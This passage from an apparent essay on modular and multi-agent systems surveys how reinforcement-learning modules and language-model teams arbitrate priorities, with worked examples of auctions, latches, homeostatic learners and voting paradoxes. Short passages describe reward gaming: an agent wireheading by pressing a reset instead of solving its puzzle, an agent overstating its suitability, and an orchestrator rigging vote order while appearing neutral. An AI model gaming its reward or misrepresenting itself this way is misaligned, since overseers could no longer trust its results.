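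*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of what goes wrong. A system can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the task. One module gets a reward of 1 for goal 1, and another gets 1 for goal 2, so going straight to either goal has a total value of 1. If both modules use Q-learning, each calculates the value of waiting as if the system will go to that module's own goal on the next step, which gives 0.9. Waiting therefore has a total value of 1.8, and since the totals are the same at every step, the system waits forever. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting has a higher total than either goal.

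With Sarsa, the modules learn from the waiting. Waiting brings no reward and is followed by more waiting, so each module's estimate shrinks by a tenth with every full update. After six updates the total falls from 1.8 to about 0.96, and the system goes to one of the goals. From then on, waiting looks worse than going, because only the module whose goal the system will reach gets a reward after the delay.

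Laroche and colleagues also saw the problem in a game like Pac-Man, with a module for each place where there might be fruit. When the modules used Q-learning with a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.4 got it moving but made the modules short-sighted. Their preferred remedy is for each module to evaluate the policy that the whole system follows. They prove that this leads to the best overall policy if every module sees the complete situation. The proof doesn't cover FindFood, which can't see the wolf and so can't predict exactly when the rabbit will turn away from the food. In their experiments, however, modules with a partial view still learned to play well.

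If a module learns from the policy the system actually follows, its Q-values already reflect what the other modules will do. For example, FindFood's value for going east depends partly on how often the system follows AvoidWolf near the wolf. We therefore can't treat the modules' preferences as fully independent of the whole and then derive the whole from them.

Priorities in Q-decomposition again come from the sizes of the rewards, so they can be set by accident. Simpkins and Isbell imagine a programmer who writes FindFood and borrows AvoidWolf from someone who used a larger reward scale. If AvoidWolf's values in the table were ten times as large, the totals would be −9.0 for east, 3.6 for north and 5.2 for west, and the rabbit would run west. AvoidWolf would in effect have priority, though neither programmer had intended it.

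### A learned arbitrator

An arbitrator can also learn which module to put in charge without using the modules' numbers. In hierarchical Q-learning, a method that Humphrys takes from Long-Ji Lin, the arbitrator learns a value $Q(x, i)$ for putting module $i$ in charge in situation $x$, and picks the module with the highest value. The rabbit's arbitrator, which learns from LiveLongProsper, works this way. We can't tell from the table of the modules' Q-values which way the rabbit would go under this rule, because that depends on what happened when the arbitrator chose each module in the past.

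The priorities are now in the arbitrator's own values, which it learned from a reward that a programmer wrote for the whole system. They can keep changing as long as the arbitrator keeps learning. On the functional account, these values could count as the rabbit's goal. Humphrys wasn't convinced that a system needs a separate component to hold them. In the house robot, for example, the arbitrator had learned to let the dirt module win when dirt was visible, and otherwise to let the recharging module win when its plug was visible. He argued that the modules could have supplied that information themselves, which is why he turned to W-learning.

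### Auctions

In Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, the modules buy and sell the right to act. They bid in each situation, the highest bidder acts, and it then sells the resulting situation to the winner of the next auction. The winner's profit is

$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\, b^{\text{highest}}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the move, $b^{\text{highest}}_{t+1}$ is the highest bid at the next step, and $b^{\text{second}}_t$ is the second-highest bid at this one, which is the price the winner pays. Suppose a module can take the rabbit to a square beside the food. The move itself earns nothing, but another module will bid 1.0 to act from there, so with $\gamma$ at 0.9 the move is worth 0.9. If the nearest rival bids 0.7, the module wins, pays 0.7 and makes a profit of 0.2.

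When the winner pays the second-highest bid, a module has no reason to bid anything other than its true value. Suppose a module values winning at 0.9 and its rival bids 0.7. The module would pay 0.7 whether it bid 0.8 or 5, and if it bid less than 0.7 it would miss a profitable purchase. If the rival had bid 1.1, the module could win only by paying 1.1 for something worth 0.9.

A module without close rivals, however, can bid far too much without losing anything. Suppose one module values a situation at 1 and another values it at 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The wrong module wins, and neither has a reason to change its bid. Under the profit formula, the module that brought about this situation also receives 100, which distorts the bids at earlier steps too. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they give every module at least one clone that values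 everything the same way, so that there is always a close rival. They prove that the modules are then in a Nash equilibrium (no module can gain by changing only its own bid) when each bids the value of its action to the whole society, assuming that the society acts as well as possible afterwards. If they all bid this way, the highest bidder is always the module whose action is best for the society.

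The proof shows that honest bidding is stable but doesn't show that agents will learn to bid honestly. In a test on a chain of six positions with a reward at the far end, societies without clones failed to find the best policy. Some bubbles remained even with clones, because bids were partly random and two clones rarely bid exactly the same amount. The version that worked best passed on to each seller only what the next winner actually paid.

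The priorities here are spread across the modules' learned bidding policies. All the money ultimately comes from one common reward, so the designer can't make a module more influential by giving it a bigger private reward, as could happen with FindFood and AvoidWolf. But the designer still chooses the common reward and the auction rules, and learning changes only the bids.

Chang and colleagues write that "the society of agents is itself an agent", but their formal definitions count any function from inputs to outputs as an agent, including the keyword router. They show that selfish modules can, under the right rules, solve a problem set for the whole society. This matters for the functional account because the value a module bids is a value for the society, and no single module has to hold all of it.

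### A shared workspace

Parts can also compete to send information to the others. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) takes this idea from global workspace theory, an account of the mind in which specialised processes communicate through a channel with very limited capacity. In the paper's driving example, one module tracks the lines on the road, another steers, and others give alerts about loud sounds or a child in the street. An alert that enters the workspace reaches every module at once and can override the normal routine.

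The competition uses attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh one piece of text against another. The workspace $M$ has a row for each of its slots, and $R$ has a row for the current state of each module. At each step the system updates the workspace:

$$M \leftarrow \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(M W^q)(R W^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R W^v$$

The system learns the matrices $W^q$, $W^e$ and $W^v$ in training. The fraction gives each module a score for how well its state matches a slot's query, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a convenient range. Softmax then turns the scores into shares, using the same formula as the insect-inspired controller, and each slot takes its new content from the modules in those proportions. In a stricter version, only the $k$ highest-scoring modules can write to the slots. Every module then reads the workspace and adds a weighted mixture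 of the slots to its own state.

$M$ appears on both sides of the formula, so what is already in the workspace affects which module gets in next. For example, an alert about a child could make modules that deal with braking more likely to get in. The system's priorities depend partly on the learned matrices, which stay the same after training, and partly on the workspace's current contents, which change at every step.

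The workspace's limited size seems to matter. When Goyal and colleagues had a system track bouncing balls, five slots worked far better than ten, although two slots did worse than no workspace. The driving example is only an illustration, and most of the experiments used images and video. The modules in these experiments have no rewards of their own, so they are not sub-agents. The workspace determines only what information the modules share, and something else has to turn that information into an action.

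### Who can change the priorities

| Rule | Where the priorities are | Who or what set them | Can the system change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The order of the layers | An engineer | No |
| Largest Q-value | The sizes of the modules' rewards | A programmer, or a search with a programmer's score | No, though Q-values change during learning |
| Bidding by loss | The sizes of the rewards, and any learned bids | As above, with experience setting the learned bids | Learned bids yes, rewards no |
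| Q-decomposition | The sizes of the rewards | A programmer, sometimes by accident | No, though Q-values change during learning |
| Learned arbitrator | The arbitrator's own Q-values | Learning, from a reward that a programmer wrote | Yes, while it is learning |
| Auction | The modules' bidding policies | Learning, under a designer's rules and reward | Yes, while they are learning |
| Shared workspace | Learned matrices and current contents | Training, and then whatever the modules wrote | Contents yes, matrices only in training |

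Under every rule in the table, different modules can win in different situations even if nothing in the system has changed except what it senses, so a change of winner need not be a change of priorities. A system changes its priorities in a stronger sense when it would now settle the same dispute differently, as the W-learning rabbit did when it stopped going east. None of these systems chooses the standard it learns by, whether that is LiveLongProsper, Humphrys's scoring formula or the common reward in the auction.

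### The same rules in teams of language models

Among language-model systems, routers come closest to fixed priority. The keyword router's priorities are set by its word list and the order in which it checks the words. A programmer wrote both, and they stay the same however many customers are misdirected. A router could instead compare several models' confidence ratings and use the answer with the highest rating. It would then be following the largest-Q-value rule and would have the same weakness, since a model that reports 90% confidence may be right less often than one that reports 70%. A router that learned from experience which model to use would be a learned arbitrator.

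Voting resembles Q-decomposition, and Laroche and colleagues list it among the ways to combine modules' advice. But an ordinary vote discards how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. In the rabbit's case, east and west would get one vote each and north would get none. Ranked voting, with two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, would give all three moves two points. Summing the Q-values picks north because it takes their sizes into account, and Russell and Zimdars count it as an advantage of their design that sub-agents report values and don't just recommend actions. A team of language models would have to score every option on a common scale to get the same benefit. A voting system's priorities lie in the rule that sets how much each vote counts. A designer normally sets that rule and the voters can't change it, but they may change one another's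 votes if they can talk first.

An orchestrator does the same job as a learned arbitrator but has much more freedom. The rabbit's arbitrator can only pick FindFood or AvoidWolf, whereas the lead agent in Anthropic's Research system writes the specialists' assignments and can revise its plan in the middle of a task. Its priorities come from its training, the developers' instructions and the user's request. There is no table of values to read them from, so an investigator would have to give the lead conflicting reports from two specialists, vary which specialist makes which claim, and see which report the lead acts on.

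The counterpart of the shared workspace is a message board that all the agents can read and write to. Goyal and colleagues consider competition for limited space essential to a shared workspace, but a message board usually has room for every message, so the agents compete for attention instead. The system's priorities then depend on which messages each agent tends to act on and which it tends to ignore. Nobody may have set these tendencies deliberately, and they can shift as the conversation goes on. When agents volunteer for a task on such a board, nothing penalises one that claims to be better suited than it is.

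Real systems often combine these rules. Codex and the staff both helped decide what OpenAI's mathematics agents did next, but someone who studied only the messages among the agents would see what looks like arbitration by message board.

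## Checking whether changing priorities makes the system adapt

Changing priorities makes a system adapt only if the changes follow its needs or the demands of its task, and the system does better with them than without them. If the rabbit tossed a coin at every step to choose between FindFood and AvoidWolf, control would keep switching between the two modules, but the rabbit would probably still starve or get caught.

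### Several needs and one body

The argument that such changes are necessary goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. In the 1960s, critics complained that computer models of thinking pursued a single goal and had no emotions, whereas people nearly always act from several motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) set out to show that a machine that does only a few things at a time could still serve many needs.

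He started with a program organised as a hierarchy. A program for walking to a certain street calls another for walking one block, which calls another for taking a step. Everything such a system does serves the single goal at the top. An animal can't survive by pursuing a single goal, because it needs food, water and sleep, and pursuing one doesn't supply the others.

The simplest solution is a queue, in which a new need waits until the animal has finished with its current goal. A goal ends when the animal achieves it, gets a result that is good enough, runs out of time, or tries everything it knows and gives up. These stopping rules keep any one goal from occupying the animal forever. But a queue works only if meeting all the needs takes a small part of the animal's time and each need arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the animal still has enough stored energy to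 last through the search for food.

A queue fails when something can't wait, such as a predator that appears while an animal is eating. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system, which must keep checking for urgent conditions while the main activity continues and be able to set that activity aside. A sudden noise, an anxious memory or a bodily need can trigger an interruption. The drive behind a bodily need grows with the hours of deprivation, and it grows faster when the body can store less of what it needs. Once the drive passes a threshold, it interrupts whatever the animal is doing. Simon thought that much of what we call emotion is the operation of this system.

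He also saw a risk that a stimulus could keep interrupting the response it provoked, so that the animal never completes it. Learning can make interruptions less necessary. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist has in effect acquired a new goal of keeping up the conversation while staying upright.

*A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) takes from this tradition the claim that people have several independent motivators, so no single top-level goal explains all their behaviour. If that is right, lacking a top-level goal can't disqualify a modular system from being an agent, because people are agents and lack one too.

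Simon's argument shows that anything with several needs, one body and an unpredictable environment must change its priorities to survive. But changing priorities isn't enough to show that a system has needs. A computer interrupts the copying of a file when someone presses a key, and we don't conclude from this that it has needs.

### Why the greatest need should not always win

If a creature interrupts what it is doing whenever another need becomes greater than the current one, it can starve even with food and water both within reach.

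Suppose that hunger and thirst each rise by 1 at every step, except that the need the creature is satisfying falls by 3 instead. Food and water are 5 steps apart. On a trip between them both needs rise by 5, which adds 10 to the total. Each step of eating or drinking then lowers one need by 3 while the other rises by 1, so the total falls by 2. A trip followed by $k$ steps of eating or drinking therefore changes the total by

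$$10 - 2k$$

The creature has to stay for more than 5 steps to be better off than before it set out.

If the creature always switches to the greater need, it never stays that long. Each step of eating changes the difference between the two needs by 4, and travelling doesn't change it. The creature leaves the food as soon as thirst is ahead, so thirst is at most 4 ahead both when it leaves and when it reaches the water. One step of drinking brings thirst level with hunger or below it. If the two are level, the creature drinks once more before leaving; otherwise it leaves immediately. After the first switch, it therefore never stays anywhere for more than 2 steps.

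If the creature starts beside the food with both needs at 10, one step of eating takes hunger to 7 and thirst to 11, so it leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 12 and thirst at 16, drinks twice, and leaves again with hunger at 14 and thirst at 10. The two needs add up to 18 at the first departure, 24 at the second and 30 at the third, and the total keeps rising by 6 with each trip. Researchers call this dithering. Each switch looks reasonable by itself, because the creature always heads for what it needs most.

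One remedy is to require a margin. If the creature switches only when the other need is ahead by more than 10, it stays at each site for at least 6 steps and the total comes down. But too large a margin lets the other need rise too far. During a stay of $k$ steps and the trips before and after it, that need rises by $k + 10$, so a stay of 20 steps would raise it by 30 and kill the creature if its limit were 25. The best margin also depends on the distance between the sites, so a margin that works in one place may be wrong in another.

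### Latches

A latch gives a system this kind of persistence. It starts an activity when a need reaches one threshold and stops it only once the need has eased to a second threshold. *Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) tested latches on simulated animals. Eating and drinking shared the highest priority, grooming a companion came next, and the animals explored when nothing else needed doing.

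An animal has a separate store of energy for each need. Every store loses 0.1 units per step, and a step of eating adds 1.1 to the food store, for a net gain of 1. The animal starts looking for food when the food store falls below a threshold $\delta$. Without a latch, it stops eating as soon as the store is back at $\delta$, so its surplus is never more than 0.9 units, which lasts for 9 steps, while the longest trip in this world takes 212. With a latch, the animal keeps eating until the store reaches a higher threshold $\phi$.

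The size of the latch is the gap between the two thresholds. A latch of 10 units leaves an animal free for 100 steps, which is less than the longest trip takes. In the experiment, animals with this latch never groomed or explored, while those with latches of 50 or 100 units did both.

A strict latch handles interruptions badly. If a companion walks away when the animal needs only a few more seconds of grooming, the latch sends the animal across the world to find another companion, because its store hasn't quite reached $\phi$. A flexible latch adds a third threshold, $\psi$, between the other two. If the animal is interrupted when its store is above $\psi$, it treats the need as satisfied for the moment and considers all its options again.

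The table gives the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that an animal spent on each activity. It leaves out travelling and searching, which took up most of the remaining time. The latches in the table are size 100, and the flexible latch has $\psi$ equal to $\delta$, so an animal reconsiders after every interruption unless its need is still urgent. The interruption figures are per bout of an activity, and each interruption forced the animal to go to a different site.

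| Latch | Interruptions | Eating and drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 886 | 0 | 0 |
| Either kind | 0 | 992 | 468 | 2,037 |
| Strict | 1 | 1,040 | 468 | 1,119 |
| Strict | 3 | 1,016 | 421 | 57 |
| Strict | 5 | 1,027 | 1 | 0 |
| Flexible | 1 | 991 | 481 | 1,723 |
| Flexible | 3 | 973 | 475 | 1,458 |
| Flexible | 5 | 970 | 474 | 1,222 |

All these animals began looking for food and water early enough to survive, so a better latch mainly gave them more time for other things. Rohlfshagen and Bryson then made survival harder by lowering $\delta$ from 200 to 40 and shrinking the latch to 5. With two interruptions, animals with a strict latch were dead for an average of 4,551 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 861 for those with a flexible latch. With three interruptions, the average was still 4,551 for the strict latch and was 1,143 for the flexible one.

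A further change brought the animals closer to Simon's design by letting hunger interrupt drinking, and thirst interrupt eating, if a store fell to a critical level of 20. This reduced the average time dead from 861 to 417 steps with two interruptions and from 1,143 to 472 with three, but increased it from 0 to 60 with one. So an emergency interrupt helps in a disruptive world but seems to be a slight handicap in a calmer one.

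In a second world, where food and water appeared at random places and ran out, the flexible latch nearly doubled exploring at the largest latch size but made no significant difference at the smallest. Rohlfshagen and Bryson recommend giving a system only a few high-level motivations, because more needs mean more interruptions, and the harm from interruptions still grows with their number. They set the thresholds by hand and used the same ones for every need.

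The animals clearly do better because of the latch, but eating and drinking always rank above grooming, and grooming above exploring. Only the set of needs that count as unsatisfied changes, and it depends on the animal's recent history as well as its present state. An animal with its food store halfway between $\delta$ and $\phi$ will keep eating if it was recently hungry and ignore food if it was recently full.

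### Ramps

Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, tried to get the same balance without as much hand-tuning. They designed their mechanism, ERGo, for characters in computer games. In one of their examples, a guard leaves his patrol to fight a fire, breaks off to chase a thief, and then returns to patrolling while the warehouse is still burning, because the signal that made him fight the fire has gone.

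ERGo gives each behaviour an activation level, $R$, and lets the behaviour with the highest level take control, provided that it can run. The levels change at each step as follows:

$$R(t) = \begin{cases} \mu \, R(t-1) & \text{if the behaviour is urgent} \\ R(t-1) + i & \text{if it is waiting} \\ R(t-1) + \mu \, i & \text{if it is active and } \omega > 0 \\ R(0) & \text{if it is active and } \omega = 0 \end{cases}$$

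Here $i$ is a fixed increase, $\mu$ is a multiplier between 1 and 2, and $\omega$ is the behaviour's "stickiness". A waiting behaviour gains activation steadily, so the system can't neglect it forever. The active behaviour gains activation slightly faster, so another with nearly as much doesn't immediately take over. When the active behaviour reaches its goal, its stickiness starts to count down, and the animal continues the behaviour until the count reaches zero. The activation then falls back to its starting level, and another behaviour takes over. Gaudl and Bryson modelled this rise and sudden drop on the activity of dopamine cells that neuroscientists think help mammals keep to a goal or switch to another.

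The urgency signal acts as Simon's interrupt. Suppose $i$ is 1, $\mu$ is 1.5, eating is active at level 20 and fleeing is waiting at 10. Without the signal, eating moves further ahead at every step. With the signal, fleeing rises to 15, 22.5 and then 33.75, while eating rises to 21.5, 23 and then 24.5, so fleeing takes over on the third step. The delay filters out a false alarm that lasts one step, but it would be dangerous if the predator needed only two steps.

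Gaudl and Bryson compared ERGo with both latches in a world much like the earlier one. Without interruptions, every animal survived under all three systems. As interruptions increased, most animals with the strict latch died, and those with ERGo survived better than those with the flexible latch. When Gaudl and Bryson raised the number of interruptions in stages to 20, animals with the flexible latch died at a higher rate than those with ERGo at each stage. Animals with ERGo kept up their eating and drinking and cut back on less essential activities, while those with the flexible latch cut back on everything roughly equally.

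The comparison doesn't settle which mechanism is better in general. ERGo animals groomed less, and animals with a hand-tuned flexible latch made better use of free time. Gaudl and Bryson accept that a different latch size or threshold might compensate for the difference in survival. The two studies also share an author and use nearly the same simulated world. Both found, however, that a system with several needs does badly if it switches too readily or if it persists regardless.

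### One learner for each need

Engineers wrote the rules for the latches and ramps. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues asked whether a system could instead learn to balance its needs, and whether it would learn better with a separate learner for each need than with one learner for all of them.

The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It could see the three-by-three block of squares around it and the levels of its own four internal stores. Each store had a target level of 5, started at 0.5 and lost 0.004 at every step. Moving to a square added some of whatever resources were there. The resources never ran out, but if the agent stayed in one corner, its other stores would run down. It had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn, and its stores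 kept draining as it learned.

Both designs received reward for bringing the stores closer to their targets, a task known as homeostasis. The single learner's reward was the reduction in an overall measure of need:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (5 - h_i)^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the level of store $i$. In the modular design, each of four learners received a reward based on its own store only, so its measure of need was just $(5 - h_i)^2$. All four learners saw the same squares and stores as the single learner did, and the two designs had about the same number of adjustable parameters, roughly 1.09 million. To choose a move, the modular system added up the four learners' Q-values.

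The weights in that sum are fixed and equal, yet the system's priorities still change without anyone telling it which need is urgent. Because the measure of need is a square, moving a store 0.1 closer to its target is worth 0.89 when the store is 4.5 away and only 0.19 when it is 1 away. A learner whose store is nearly empty predicts larger rewards, so its Q-values differ more between moves and have more influence on the total. Once the store is full, the learner has less influence.

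The experiments compared how much random exploration each design needed. A learner that always takes the move it currently thinks best may never discover a better one, so programmers usually make it act at random for a while. The single learner improved as this random period was lengthened, up to 10,000 steps. The modular system matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular system's learners explore for one another. When the learner for one resource takes the agent to the corner it prefers, the other three see squares they wouldn't have chosen to visit.

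Halfway through another run, the experimenters fixed one store at 20, a level the agent had never encountered, for the rest of the run. The modular system kept the other three stores near their targets, while the single learner's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula. A store stuck 15 units from its target contributes 50,625 to the sum under the square root. If another store then moves from 1 unit away to 0.9, $D$ falls by less than 0.001. If all the other stores were at their targets, the same movement would reduce $D$ by 0.19. So one need that the agent could no longer affect made the rewards for the rest about 250 times smaller. The modular learners avoided this problem because their rewards were separate. This is an advantage of keeping needs apart, but a single learner whose reward added up the four squares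 would have had it too.

The peer-reviewed follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. It confirmed the benefits for exploration and found that modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of conflicting needs grew. A later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cites the result as a sign that modular designs are more efficient in complex environments, but does not independently replicate it.

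A system doesn't need separate learners to adapt, at least when it has only two needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) used a single learner for a problem with two resources, and its agent continued to explore and forage to keep its internal state in balance. The advantage that Dulberg and colleagues found for separate learners may matter more as the number of needs grows.

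They also left open whether an arbitrator that learned to reweight the needs would do better than a fixed sum. Research on learning several tasks in succession uses a similar idea. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes systems that keep different policies and activate or weight them selectively, to learn something new without losing what they already know. These policies don't have separate needs, however, so success there wouldn't show that reweighting improves homeostasis.

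A more basic problem is that a system can keep its needs low without dealing with its environment. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies this in small puzzle worlds where an agent must, for example, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent has three needs, to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, and the agent's internal reward is the fall in the sum of their squares. The agent can also use a "press" that resets all three needs to zero. At the starting levels, a press gives a reward of 0.75, while satisfying the need to grasp gives about 0.25. If later rewards count in full, the rewards in an episode add up to the starting sum of squares minus the final one, so an agent that meets its needs by acting in the puzzle can't earn more in total than the 0.75 it could get from one press.

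A system is wireheading when it obtains its reward by tampering with the measure of success. An agent that does this has adapted well to its own needs, and it would pass a test that measured only those needs. Anyone testing for adaptation therefore also has to check whether the agent tampered with the measure.

### When teams of language models reorganise

For a team of language models, which has no hunger to regulate, the comparable test is whether it reassigns roles when its task changes and performs better as a result.

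Project Sid (2024) was an early attempt at this within individual AI characters. The company Altera ran large simulated societies of these characters in the game Minecraft. Each character consisted of modules that ran at the same time, such as those for talking and for moving. Such modules can easily contradict each other, so that a character agrees to help someone and then walks away. Altera added a module called the cognitive controller, which received a condensed selection of information from the other modules, made a high-level decision and broadcast it to the modules that produced speech and movement. This combined an arbitrator with something like a shared workspace. The controller could turn a character's attention from a conversation to a threat, but its judgement of what mattered came mostly from the language model behind it, not from learning how that character's earlier decisions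 had turned out.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) trains the arbitrator itself. An orchestrator picks which agent acts next based on the state of the task. Reinforcement learning trains it to choose sequences of agents that reach good answers with little computation. Training improved the system's performance and reduced the computation it used. It also made the pattern of consultation more compact and more cyclic, with work returning to agents that had already contributed. Among language-model teams, this is the closest counterpart to the rabbit's learned arbitrator.

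The more the best way of organising a team varies from task to task, the more the team could gain from such flexibility. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) measured this variation across 180 configurations, which combined models from three families, four sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. The simplest way was to use a single agent. In the others, several agents worked independently, worked under an orchestrator, discussed the task among themselves, or combined an orchestrator with discussion.

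Teams with an orchestrator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On web research, they did almost the same as a single agent (a 0.2% difference), while teams whose agents communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also gained little or nothing once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

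The same study found that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and by 4.4 when an orchestrator coordinated them. An orchestrator therefore has a definite function in limiting errors, but the experiment with loop-back authority found that giving a manager more power doesn't necessarily improve the work.

The experimenters fixed each team's organisation in advance, so their results show what a team could gain by adapting, but not that any team adapts. They correctly predicted the best organisation for 87% of held-out configurations, which suggests that a well-designed orchestrator could learn to do the same. On the planning task, it would have to learn to give all the work to one agent.

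### How far adaptation counts towards agency

A thermostat uses a latch, which turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it doesn't constantly switch back and forth. An animal in Rohlfshagen and Bryson's world with only one need would work the same way. Responding to a need, even with sensible persistence, is therefore weak evidence of agency.

The evidence is stronger when one body has several needs. When the simulated animal leaves the water because its food store has reached a critical level, the state of its water store alone doesn't explain why it left, and the state of its food store alone doesn't explain how long it had waited. We have to refer to how the animal as a whole balances the two. On the functional account, this kind of explanation might justify attributing goals to the whole. But a full description of the separate needs and the rule for combining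 them might explain everything that "the animal's goals" would.

Dulberg's modular system is a good test of that possibility. It keeps all four stores near their targets, although each of its learners is rewarded for only one. If one store is fixed at 20, the system still protects the other three, and the simplest prediction is that the whole is trying to stay in balance. The single learner, which has no parts to unify, pursues the same balance. Observing only that a system adapts to keep its stores in balance therefore doesn't reveal which of the two designs it has, or whether there is one agent or four.

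Adaptation may count for more under the self-maintenance standard. Unlike the rabbit, an animal in the latching experiments stays dead for the rest of the run if it lets a vital store run out. Eating therefore helps to keep it going, much as pumping does for a cell. But a programmer decided that an empty store means death, and the animal doesn't build or repair anything by eating. The language-model teams are further from the standard, since a team that organises itself badly gets a worse score but continues to exist.

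The source of the adaptation also matters. A flexible latch responds well to the interruptions its designers expected, using the fixed thresholds they set. A trained orchestrator can arrive at an arrangement that nobody planned, which makes it harder to attribute each decision to the designer. But in both cases, people chose what counts as doing well.

Successful adaptation also doesn't guarantee that a system's choices are consistent with one another. A creature could keep its hunger and thirst safely low on average and still waste resources undoing what it had just done, as long as food was plentiful enough to make up for the loss.

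## Checking whether the system's choices are consistent

The dithering creature wasted effort because its hunger and thirst kept changing. A system can also undo its own work when its needs stay the same and each module has consistent preferences. In that case, the rule that combines those preferences causes the problem.

### A majority that goes in circles

Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, describes a version of the rabbit that also has to find a mate. Suppose its three modules rank three places like this:

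| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | Meadow | Thicket | Hill |
| AvoidWolf | Thicket | Hill | Meadow |
| FindMate | Hill | Meadow | Thicket |

The rabbit moves whenever a majority of its modules would rather be somewhere else. It starts in the meadow, where AvoidWolf and FindMate prefer the hill, so it goes there. On the hill, FindFood and AvoidWolf prefer the thicket, so it moves again. In the thicket, FindFood and FindMate prefer the meadow, so the rabbit returns to where it began.

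The rabbit has now used energy on three journeys and gained nothing. A majority of its modules supported each move, but all three would have done better if it had stayed at home. If someone could take a little energy from the rabbit in exchange for each move, they could continue until it had none left, as long as each amount was small enough for the majority to think the move worthwhile.

Cycles like this are fairly rare when preferences are random, since only 12 of the 216 ways three modules can rank three places produce one. But designers give modules different jobs because the jobs conflict, so the modules' preferences are not random.

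The voters can stop the cycling by choosing between two of the places and then between the winner and the third. If they start with the meadow and the thicket, the meadow wins but then loses to the hill. If they start with the thicket and the hill, the thicket wins but then loses to the meadow. Whichever place enters last wins, so the order determines the result. In a team of language models, an orchestrator that chose the order could get any of the three outcomes while appearing only to count votes.

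Adding up the modules' Q-values avoids cycles because each place gets one total, and totals can be ranked. But this works only if the modules' values are comparable.

### Judgements that contradict each other

Voting can also make a group contradict itself about facts. Suppose three language-model agents review a software update. They all agree that the company should release it if, and only if, it fixes the fault and is secure.

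| | Does it fix the fault? | Is it secure? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the update fixes the fault, that it is secure, and that the company should not release it. List and Pettit have studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, as an obstacle to forming group agents.

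The team could vote only on the two premises and work out the conclusion from them. Its judgements would then be consistent, but it would release the update even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would hold the update back, but it couldn't give a reason that most of its members accept. Someone who thinks the team is an agent could cite the first method as support, because it produces a conclusion that is hard to attribute to the members individually.

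### Why no rule of arbitration is ideal

A better voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied his theorem to modular systems, with the modules as voters and the choice of an action as the election. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that an ideal arbitration rule would have:

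- **Universality:** the rule can handle any set of modules, whatever they prefer.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers a certain action, the system takes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the system's ranking of two actions depends only on how the modules compare those two, whatever they think of any other action.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the system's choice.
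- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way all the time.

No arbitration rule has all five properties when there are three or more actions. The rabbit normally has four moves, so even this toy system's rule must lack at least one of the properties.

The theorem assumes that the rule ranks the actions from best to worst. Majority voting between pairs of options has all five properties, and it fails this assumption only because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem shows that any rule that always gives a consistent ranking must lack at least one of the five.

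The arbitration rules described earlier lack different properties. A fixed ranking of modules makes the top module a dictator whenever it has a preference. Ranked voting lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives. When FindFood ranked the moves east, north, west and AvoidWolf ranked them in reverse, each move got two points. If AvoidWolf now moves north to last place, east gets three points and west still has two. East now beats west, although neither module has changed how it ranks those two moves. Simpkins and Isbell want this independence because it stops a module from swaying the result by misreporting its preferences.

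Giving up universality is sometimes harmless. If the places lie along a path, and each module ranks places lower the further they are from its favourite, majority votes never produce a cycle of preferences. A designer who knows that the modules' preferences will always have this shape can safely use majority voting.

Adding up Q-values is not scale-invariant. The theorem holds only if rescaling includes adding a constant to all of a module's values as well as multiplying them. If rescaling meant only multiplying, the arbitrator could avoid the theorem's conclusion, at least when every Q-value is positive, by multiplying the modules' values for each action instead of adding them. Making one module's values ten times as large would then make every product ten times as large, leaving the order of the actions unchanged.

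### Numbers on different scales

Scale invariance matters most when different people write the modules. Multiplying AvoidWolf's Q-values by 10 changed the rabbit's summed choice from north to west, which made the rabbit too cautious. In an example from Simpkins, a mismatch in scale kills the rabbit. The wolf is directly between the rabbit and the food, and AvoidWolf receives 0.5 for each safe step.

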